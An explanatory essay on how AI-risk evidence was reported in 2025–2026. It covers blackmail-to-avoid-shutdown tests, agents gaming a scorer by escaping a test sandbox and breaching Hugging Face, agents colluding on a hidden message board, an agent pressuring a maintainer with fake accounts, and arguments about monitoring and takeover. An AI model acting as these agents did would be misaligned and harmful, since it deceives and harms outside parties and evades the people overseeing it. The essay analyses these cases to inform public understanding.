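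According to the official transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), Clark replied that American companies publish such research, so Congress would hear about the behaviour if it arose in American models but not if it arose in Chinese ones, "which is where severe risks could come from". Dunn asked whether Chinese AI could go into a "sleeper mode" and change its behaviour after six months. Clark said that Anthropic's research had shown that somebody could plant a hidden trigger of this kind, and that checking one model for it would take a team about a month. Dunn said he was not sure he felt "a lot better". A few minutes later, Representative Dusty Johnson said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", and concluded that America had to win.

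An American company had tested its own model and found a fault that its American rivals' models shared. Within one exchange, the finding was being used to argue for a race against China. Clark's point about secrecy was reasonable, but four of the five models in the table above are American, and winning the race would not fix the fault in them.

A year later, the retellings differed even more. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, as saying of the models that "every single one of them went outside of their credentials and permissions" and burrowed into systems they were not authorised to enter. In the blackmail tests, the researchers had given the models access to the email account, so Atkins's description added a break-in that had not occurred.

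### Was the result engineered?

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called the study irresponsible on the same programme. He said its designers had to "iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get a headline, that blackmail was "really the only logical result" of the setup, and that the AI was following instructions and not scheming.

Sacks was right that the result took a lot of effort to produce. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, wrote in a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* that the team had gone through hundreds of prompts. They kept adding details to close off alternatives: the chief executive was unreachable, colleagues had already failed to change the decision, and the deadline was near. But Sacks's logic was wrong, because a model could always accept its replacement, and some usually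 did. The prompt also didn't tell the models to blackmail anyone.

He also left out the most informative part of Lynch's account. The team had tuned its prompts on one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same prompts then worked unchanged on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. This indicates that the models share a weakness, which the result on Claude alone could not have shown. Because the researchers kept whatever worked best on Claude, the tuning inflated its rate, but it inflated the other companies' rates much less.

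The newsletter article *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* makes a more moderate version of the objection. It argues that the behaviour had not appeared outside the laboratory and took a skilled team to produce, so the results reflect corner cases and existing safety training mostly works. This is a fair reading of the evidence available in mid-2025, although a corner case matters more once millions of people use agents every day.

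The usual reply is that safety tests are designed to find failures. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such tests are meant to show that a behaviour exists and which framings bring it out, not what models typically do. The post also suggests measuring how long it takes people to elicit the behaviour, to get closer to estimating its likelihood. By that measure, Sacks's 200 attempts are a useful result, and researchers should routinely publish such counts.

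That reply is a better defense of the researchers than of the people who retold their work. Anyone who defends a test as showing only what is possible cannot also quote its percentages as a forecast.

Lynch also reports a result that could mean tests understate the danger. Claude blackmailed in 55% of runs when it concluded that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it concluded that it was in a test, so models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. But the researchers did not control which conclusion Claude reached, so whatever made a run seem real may also have made blackmail more likely.

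### What real use added

Sacks said that after a year "we actually have not seen any examples of this behavior in the wild". Nobody seems to have produced an example of an AI using blackmail to avoid a shutdown. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case, in which an agent offered code to a volunteer-run software project. After the volunteer in charge rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. No researcher had limited the agent's options. This is one incident, and public shaming falls short of blackmail, but the claim of "no examples" now needed careful wording.

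Lynch and colleagues also ran new simulations. They warned readers not to take the frequencies at face value, because they had searched for interesting failures and tailored details to the models they were working with.

Broader evidence came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had access to internal information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that, on hard tasks, routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain lasting power. METR put little weight on staged demonstrations in reaching these conclusions.

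Evidence from real use thus only partly supported each side. Misconduct was common, which critics who called the laboratory tests "engineered" had not predicted, but its apparent purpose was the mundane one of getting tasks marked as done. Agents that fake their results are already a nuisance to the organizations that use them. The evidence from early 2026 doesn't settle whether the same habit leads to something worse as agents gain more authority.

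Meanwhile the original finding went out of date. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had never resorted to blackmail in the test. The company traced the earlier models' behavior mainly to its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and had not prepared them to act as agents.

Anthropic's experiments show that a model can score zero on a well-known test because it has learned the test rather than because it is safer. Training a model on good behaviour in situations very like the test cut its misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Adding reasoning about values to the same examples brought it down to 3%. A far smaller set of examples, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well on the test and better on a separate, wider assessment. Sonnet 4.5,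 a released model, came close to zero after training on test-like situations, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar ones much more often than later models did. Anthropic also acknowledged that its checks could not yet rule out a model choosing catastrophic action on its own. Quoting the 96% as a description of current Claude models therefore exaggerates the danger, though Anthropic does not claim that the zero proves they are safe.

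### Two pictures of the future

Readers can leave out the conditions of a scenario as easily as those of an experiment. In April 2025, two long essays gave opposing views of where AI was heading.

*AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a month-by-month story in which AI learns to do the work of programmers and then of AI researchers. Each generation speeds up the creation of the next until the systems far surpass people. In one ending, developers slow down and keep control. In the other, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. Kokotajlo wrote that the team was highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. Vice President Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

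*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to change how they work are separate stages, and that the last is slow. They therefore expect the economic effects to take decades and people to remain in charge throughout. They regard catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative, and recommend making society resilient to many kinds of failure rather than taking drastic measures against one. They present the essay as a worldview and do not try to prove it.

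| | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | AI could soon automate its own development and become superintelligent | AI will transform society gradually, as earlier technologies did |
| Time frame | A few years, with months attached | Decades, with no dates |
| How firmly stated | One concrete scenario among many | A worldview that includes predictions |
| Easiest misreading | "Experts predict extinction by 2030" | "AI is nothing special" |

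Both misreadings spread. Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide in September 2025 explaining that "normal" did not mean mundane. Kokotajlo's team had a harder time correcting the misreading of their work because its title included a year. Readers were also prone to the conjunction fallacy, since the details that made the story convincing also made it less likely to happen exactly as told.

The confusion between scenario and forecast was plainest around the end of 2025, when Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a new model with later dates. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, implied that Kokotajlo had set a date for extinction and then moved it. The article itself noted that extinction had been one possible ending of the scenario and that the new forecast gave no date for it. It also quoted Kokotajlo as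 saying "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", so the reported delay was measured from a prediction he had not made. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in this round of coverage.

Then the forecast moved earlier. The newspaper had put autonomous programming in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's own median for that milestone, the date he thought it as likely to fall before as after, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group judged in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At that rate, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen three to ten months late. The group was assessing its own forecast, and progress in programming does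 not test the scenario's final chapter. Still, the early chapters of a scenario that many readers had dismissed as fiction were less than a year behind schedule.

The August forecasts also applied only if developers went as fast as they technically could. In July, the same group had proposed slowing research so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040, Axios reported. The forecasts are consistent with that proposal because they describe what would happen if nobody intervened, but a headline that leaves out this condition makes the two look contradictory.

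The other side's revisions are harder to trace, because readers can check little of a claim about decades after 18 months. In November 2025 the two sides published a joint list of points on which they agreed. They accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until it became far more capable and autonomous, and that a system able to do nearly everything people can would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagreed mainly over whether such a system was coming soon.

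### Mythos and the charge of marketing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said showed "a leap" in finding software weaknesses and working out how to exploit them. It gave access only to selected organisations, so they could secure their own software before others had similar tools, and offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 seven years earlier because it was worried about possible harm, but outsiders could test Anthropic's claim about Mythos within weeks.

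Officials in several countries quickly met banks to assess the risk, and by early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Security specialists were calmer. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but said that what people knew about its use in the field did not justify the response.

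Some critics went further and called the warning an advertisement. A company that describes its product as too dangerous to sell is also telling customers how powerful it is. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should read all such release documents as advertising aimed at customers and investors, and objects to commentators who repeat them with little analysis. It adds that this does not make everything in them false. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, one of the commentators it criticises, had made an explanatory video within days of the announcement. Asked whether he had overstated the danger, Wiblin put the odds at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

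The charges of advertising and regulatory capture both concern motive, which outsiders can leave aside when they can measure the product. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the renamed body that followed the Bletchley summit, tested Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from its predecessors, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

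The fullest public review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), came in June from the research group Epoch AI. It distinguishes discovering a weakness in software from exploiting one that is already known. An attacker needs both skills, and the announcement had mentioned them together.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of test results on exploitation into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval, 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI explains that some sceptics who considered the two models equally good had often relied on results for an earlier version of Mythos, or on tests too easy to show a difference between them.

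The evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's credits had also paid for a great deal more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the code of curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than those tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws, though it could also mean that curl had few left. Mythos did seem to raise fewer false alarms overall and to help in judging which flaws were serious, which saves people time.

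Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities were more than hype, and that if they became widely available, companies would have to fix software much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. The word "leap" is therefore accurate for half of Anthropic's claim. The review doesn't settle Evans's objection, because real attackers may lack the money, patience or access to use a model well even if it scores far above trend on tests.

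The warning also had a consequence that an advertiser would not have wanted when, in June, the US Commerce Department restricted Mythos's successors under its powers to keep technology from foreign armies and spies. The government gave no official explanation, according to a news report reproduced in *Lawmakers demand answers*, from Rep. Liccardo's office, so outsiders could not tell whether officials were relying on Anthropic's description of the danger or on their own evidence.

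In May 2026, two months before agents escaped from tests, METR considered both what a model might try, as the blackmail tests had, and what a model could do, which had been the issue with Mythos. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started small deployments of themselves without permission, but could not have kept them running against a serious effort to find them and shut them down.

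## July to early September 2026: AI agents escape from tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to "an autonomous AI agent system". The company didn't know whose agents they were, and it reported the break-in to the police. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

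The blackmail results and the warning about Mythos had both come from the company that built the models. This time the victim reported the attack before the developer knew it was responsible, so it was hard to dismiss the story as marketing. The target was also a real company, unlike the fictional one in the blackmail tests.

### What OpenAI disclosed in July

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been taking an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to attack one specified program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its released models from hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum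 ability.

OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. It did not use the word "rogue". The next day, Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI had said its models "went rogue", a phrase that suggests a rebellion. The article also quoted Sam Altman's much drier phrase, "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models".

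A week later, OpenAI added that the more capable of the two models was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also said the agents had used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services during the attack.

According to the July account, OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally. That was true, but the account left out that the alert leading to the discovery came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data.

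### What the August reports added

On 26 August, OpenAI published its account in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down.

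OpenAI's documents showed that the trouble had started two months before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and advise that they need not stop the test |
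| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service; OpenAI repairs it, which happens to wipe the message board |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts the tests, and agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster; an alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them with the attack |

OpenAI conceded that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs. The leaders who handled the crash in early July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

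The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took passwords and a limited amount of internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's customers lost nothing. In July, Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

The largest surprise was how many agents had worked together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Some assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents.

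Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI treats the search for solutions as a main motive, while Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed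 the scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without the attack.

The agents were not trying to rule anyone, and they were not innocently confused about the rules, so neither of the usual explanations fits this very well.

The METR and Redwood investigation is the best independent evidence about the incident, but it has serious limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and could not read all of the more than one thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that it may have misled them. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from what they published. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, whether the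 agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or the days after 13 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems.

### Anthropic, Meta and the British institute

Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AISI also disclosed cases that summer. METR noted, in a proposal described by The Decoder, that Anthropic had reported agents leaving their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR wanted independent investigators to examine every serious incident of this kind, and had itself documented dozens of milder ones across the leading companies.

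AISI's case involved Claude Mythos 5, a successor to the model that Anthropic had restricted in April. During a July test, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website about the OpenAI case for general readers, quotes AISI's finding that the agent included a genuine bug fix as cover. AISI said no harm resulted.

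AISI had left internet access on, so the agent did not have to break out of anything, and "escaped" is a poor word for what happened. The deceit was still more personal than most of what OpenAI's agents did, because it put pressure on a particular person. AISI reported in October that when it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. This weakens the possible excuse that the agent took the maintainer for part of the exercise.

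### What 1,200, 700 and 533 count

Wijk and colleagues define the three best-known numbers from the Hugging Face incident, and none of them is a count of escaped agents.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched in the tests |
| About 1,200 | Agents that took part on the main message board between 8 and 13 July |
| About 700 | Agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face |
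| 533 | Agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began |
| Over 90% of the 533 | Those among them that quickly joined the attack |

The investigators use 533 as the denominator to show how readily agents that were already talking to one another joined in. At least 480 of the 533 did. Most of the rest of the 700 reached the board later.

Two days after the report came out, Leech and Fraser (2026) attached its figures to the wrong groups of agents in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*. They wrote that more than 700 agents used the board to discuss cheating and that 533 joined the attack. This understates the number of attackers by about 170, so it's hard to see the error as an attempt to frighten anyone. The article is otherwise detailed and includes a useful list of misunderstandings, such as the belief that OpenAI had asked the agents to hack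 Hugging Face.

Another of its figures makes the agents sound more alarming than the evidence supports. Leech and Fraser report that two-thirds of new attackers were "apparently motivated by power-seeking". The number comes from an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 66 of which showed a broader interest in getting hold of shared infrastructure or passwords. But the labels overlapped, and 97 of the 100 wanted access to the scorer or information about it. When the investigators had an AI system pick one main motive for each agent, about 60% wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely. An agent that collects passwords to pass a test is in a sense acquiring power, and a more dangerous agent might begin the same way, but "motivated by" suggests that power was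 the aim.

They also write that around 50 agents declined to join, which is the number left after subtracting the 90% from 533. Not joining quickly is different from refusing, although both reports quote agents that refused.

The website *The Hugging Face Incident* says that 1,200 agents "broke out and started coordinating". The agents did break the isolation that OpenAI had intended, because they talked to one another. But most readers will picture 1,200 programs loose online, and an agent could use the board without ever reaching the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary that one of the investigators posted the day after the report, has the plain verb "used" instead. The website also says that three agents considered warning people, but three is only the low end of the report's range.

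Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported "thousands" of agents on the board, perhaps by confusing the agents that used it with those that OpenAI had launched. Defense One (2026) wrote that hundreds had collaborated to escape, "even sacrificing themselves". That number is correct for the attack. The agents sacrificed their chance of passing a test, and sometimes the rest of their run.

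A politician could have accurately said in one sentence that about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on a real company, and that their developer believed it had isolated them from one another. That sentence is at least as alarming as the inaccurate versions, and an opponent who checked it would find it true.

### The RubyGems packages

A second case led to an argument over a word. RubyGems is a public library from which programmers download code written in Ruby. On 12 May Maciej Mensfeld, of its security team, announced "a major malicious attack" involving hundreds of packages, and the library temporarily stopped accepting new accounts. At the time, nobody had publicly connected the incident with OpenAI.

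In September three researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, published evidence that OpenAI's agents were behind the RubyGems attack. Willison (2026) sets out their reasons in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and an AI model seemed to have written the code. The packages also collected the same sort of files, by similar means, as agents that had taken over some disused wikis, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found this link to the wiki agents the most convincing evidence and thought OpenAI's involvement very likely.

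Within three days, news reports differed on how certain it was that the agents were responsible. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, wrote that researchers "confirm" that the agents had uploaded hundreds of malicious packages. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, wrote that researchers "believe" the agents were responsible. "Believe" was the better verb, because the evidence was circumstantial and OpenAI was still investigating.

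It is harder to say whether the packages were "malicious". Security teams use the word for what code does, and some of these packages tried to steal the keys that control people's accounts, though Willison says it isn't clear whether they succeeded. Most other people use it for a wish to do harm. Many of the packages were gathering public documents from British government websites, apparently for a research task, and someone who looked only at that purpose might call them benign. One agent labelled its own code a "malicious crawler", but it may have been using the term as a programmer would. It would avoid both words and tell a legislator more to say that agents flooded a public library with packages, apparently to do research, and that some of the packages tried to steal keys.

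The researchers reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. Willison thought OpenAI either still could not find the attack in its own records or had found it and decided to say nothing. It may also have still been checking. On 28 July OpenAI had written that its review had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. That could be true even if its agents attacked RubyGems, but it gave readers little idea of how many smaller cases there might be. Reuters, quoted in *The Hugging Face Incident*, later reported that outside investigators had found OpenAI's agents using more than ten other websites to communicate without permission.

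### Half way to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, who co-led METR's part of the investigation, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases, in a passage that Defense One quoted. She felt it was more than halfway to an AI takeover. Others saw it as a security failure by a company that had run hacking software with its safeguards off and then missed the alarms.

The first two steps of the invented five-step scenario happened in July. The other three are surviving discovery (probability 0.3), gaining resources (0.2) and resisting all attempts to stop the agent (0.1). If these probabilities stay the same, the chance that such an episode completes all five steps rises from 0.43% to 0.6%. If somebody also raises the probability of surviving discovery to 0.6 because of the incident, the chance becomes 1.2%.

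The events of June and July make a reasonable case for raising the estimated chance that AI agents would survive discovery. Staff found the activity on 27 June and let it continue. In early July they removed the agents' access and wiped their message board without realising what it was. The agents had a new board within about a day of the tests restarting. On 19 July agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of a system.

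But the agents had survived discovery by people who did not understand what they had found. Once OpenAI understood, it stopped the tests within about a day. The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers to run, so they had not got far with the last step. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, and the attack faded. The investigators could not establish why they stopped.

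A reader who counts the third and fourth steps as complete, because the agents outlasted two interventions and took over other people's servers, has only the last step left and gets 10%, while one who thinks neither has really happened gets 0.6%. The two can agree on every fact in both reports and still disagree about whether an unrecognised discovery counts as a discovery and whether stolen passwords count as resources that could keep an agent running.

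"More than half way" is also ambiguous in a chain like this. Two steps out of five is 40% of the way, and four is 80%. But the first two steps in the invented example were the easy ones, so the odds against completing all five were about 230 to 1 at the start and still about 166 to 1 after those two. A person can therefore feel the world has come more than half way and still think a takeover unlikely.

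All these figures describe an episode that is still running, and this one is over. For the next episode, the calculation starts again from the first step, so doubling the chance of surviving discovery doubles the chance of a complete run from 0.43% to 0.86%. Over a hundred independent episodes, the chance of at least one complete run rises from 35% to 58%. It would fall again if companies learned from the summer's escapes, and the people who saw those escapes as a security failure were really arguing about whether companies can.

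OpenAI's own results give them some support. The company found that the instructions and controls around its public products cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had by then used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring. Monitoring also works only if people act on it, which they did not do on 27 June. Axios reported that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

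The two readings are more compatible than they sounded. Poor security explains how the agents got so far, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack that many had recognised as out of bounds. OpenAI's first account was mostly about security, but in August the company called the incident a "warning shot" and said it had paused part of the training of its newest models, at significant cost.

### The first political responses

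The White House was monitoring the incident. Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, wrote an article about a "kill switch". State legislators proposed a safety pact, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal opened inquiries. All of this came before the resignations and President Trump's posts in September.

In the July incident, OpenAI was able to stop the tests and did so once it knew what was happening. But for almost eight weeks after the first signs, the people who could have stopped them either did not know or did not think it necessary. A duty to act on alarms and tell the victims would have addressed this better than a kill switch, meaning a way to turn a system off. A kill switch might matter a great deal with a later agent running on computers its developer did not control.

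The states had a gap to fill, because the clause on loss of control in California's SB 53 did not cover an attack that took passwords and private code but injured nobody. The senators' inquiries could also be useful, because the independent investigators had agreed not to assess how OpenAI responded. But Hawley and Blumenthal's own bill defined loss of control so broadly that the Hugging Face attack would be one more case of a model disobeying its instructions.

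The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, offered a severity scale as an alternative to words such as "rogue" and "escaped", which don't distinguish between degrees of severity. "Escaped" can describe both an agent that looks up an answer on a forbidden website and one that takes over a power station. Forlini (2026) used "rogue" in the headline, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and wrote in a caption that the agents had "escaped [OpenAI's] control". The agents had certainly escaped their test environment. Whether they had also escaped OpenAI's control depends on whether a company controls something that it could switch off but hasn't noticed.

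Grading an incident forces people to specify what was bad about it. The Hugging Face attack looks like deviation, the mildest of the three degrees that Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025, if it is judged by how easily OpenAI contained it after 19 July. It looks closer to bounded loss of control if the weeks before are included. The damage was modest for such a deep break-in, but the coordination was beyond anything previously reported. A single grade would have to average these or choose between them, so it would be better to also publish separate judgements of how much harm the agents did, how long they went unnoticed, and how hard they were to stop.

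## September 2026: extinction warnings and the charge of a hoax

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Six days later, the US president called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

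### Twelve days

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon's claim that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. According to Fortune (2026), he put the chance that AI would kill all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

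The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake.

Other people had been saying similar things for years, but according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), this thread had 169 million views by 13 September. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had attracted. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that the earlier warnings failed to spread because the public was less receptive, and that OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics and the July attack on Hugging Face had changed this.

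On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive also argued, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though not stop training them. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the July attack showed what a misaligned group of agents would do. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also wanted AI companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman wrote that weekend that pacing would be "well worth this cost", and Elon Musk also supported a slowdown.

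Trump answered on 14 September with six posts on his own network, Truth Social. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him.

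On 19 September, five days after including "all other things bad" in what he called a hoax, Trump posted about an "AI Force" and an "AI Czar". He promised not to hinder the industry but said the government would be "looking for BAD", using the existing criminal and civil justice system.

### A forecast that falls due in 2027

In the most quoted sentence of his essay, Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the July swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a large collection of computers that an intruder controls, often without their owners noticing. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya attack, one of the costliest on record, did about $10 billion of damage.

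Amodei's forecast had two conditions, that the swarm would be more capable than July's and that it would be about as misaligned. News reports tended to omit both. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) included the first in its opening paragraph but not in its headline. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported a warning that swarms could take over the internet "as soon as six months from now", the near end of Amodei's range. ABC News ended its quotation just before the word "botnet", leaving readers to guess what a takeover of the internet would look like.

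Amodei forecast that a swarm of AI agents would be able to seize the internet by some point between 12 March and 12 September 2027, but that ability could exist without anyone seeing it used. If the internet is still working normally in late 2027, he could say that a swarm was able to seize it and didn't, or that companies had slowed down in time. Checking the forecast would require testing the ability directly, perhaps by releasing agents into a sealed copy of a large network while human defenders tried to remove them.

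In early 2026, METR assessed that agents could not keep unauthorised deployments running against a serious effort to shut them down. That assessment provides a baseline for such a test. Amodei's forecast implies that agents would be able to do this worldwide within about 18 months of the assessment.

"Persistent" is the hardest part of the sentence to justify, because programs have long been able to spread quickly. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program of a few hundred bytes, infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, but administrators then removed it. The July agents could plan far better than a worm, but they ran commands on only 41 of Hugging Face's servers and depended on OpenAI's computers to keep running. Amodei's evidence therefore supports the claim that a swarm might try to take over the internet, but it gives much less support to the claim that one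 could keep control while the world's security teams worked to regain it.

Amodei also gave no probability. A person might worry about a 2% risk or a 60% risk, and governments would want to respond differently to each. Still, his warning is easier to check than most in this debate because he named a mechanism and a deadline.

### What "more than 10%" measures

Hubinger's figure is his personal estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone by about September 2036. It leaves out futures in which AI takes control and people survive. In *My views on “doom”*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2023) wrote that people often confuse these two outcomes, and that he thought there was a good chance of a bad future without extinction. A person's p(doom), the popular name for a stated probability of AI catastrophe, can therefore vary a great deal depending on which outcome is meant.

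Hubinger's estimate is stronger than an older one that sounds identical. Carlsmith's 2022 figure was also more than 10%, but it covered any existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI and ran to 2070, while Hubinger counted only extinction and allowed ten years. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considered the current risks low, so nearly all of his 10% must come from systems that do not exist yet.

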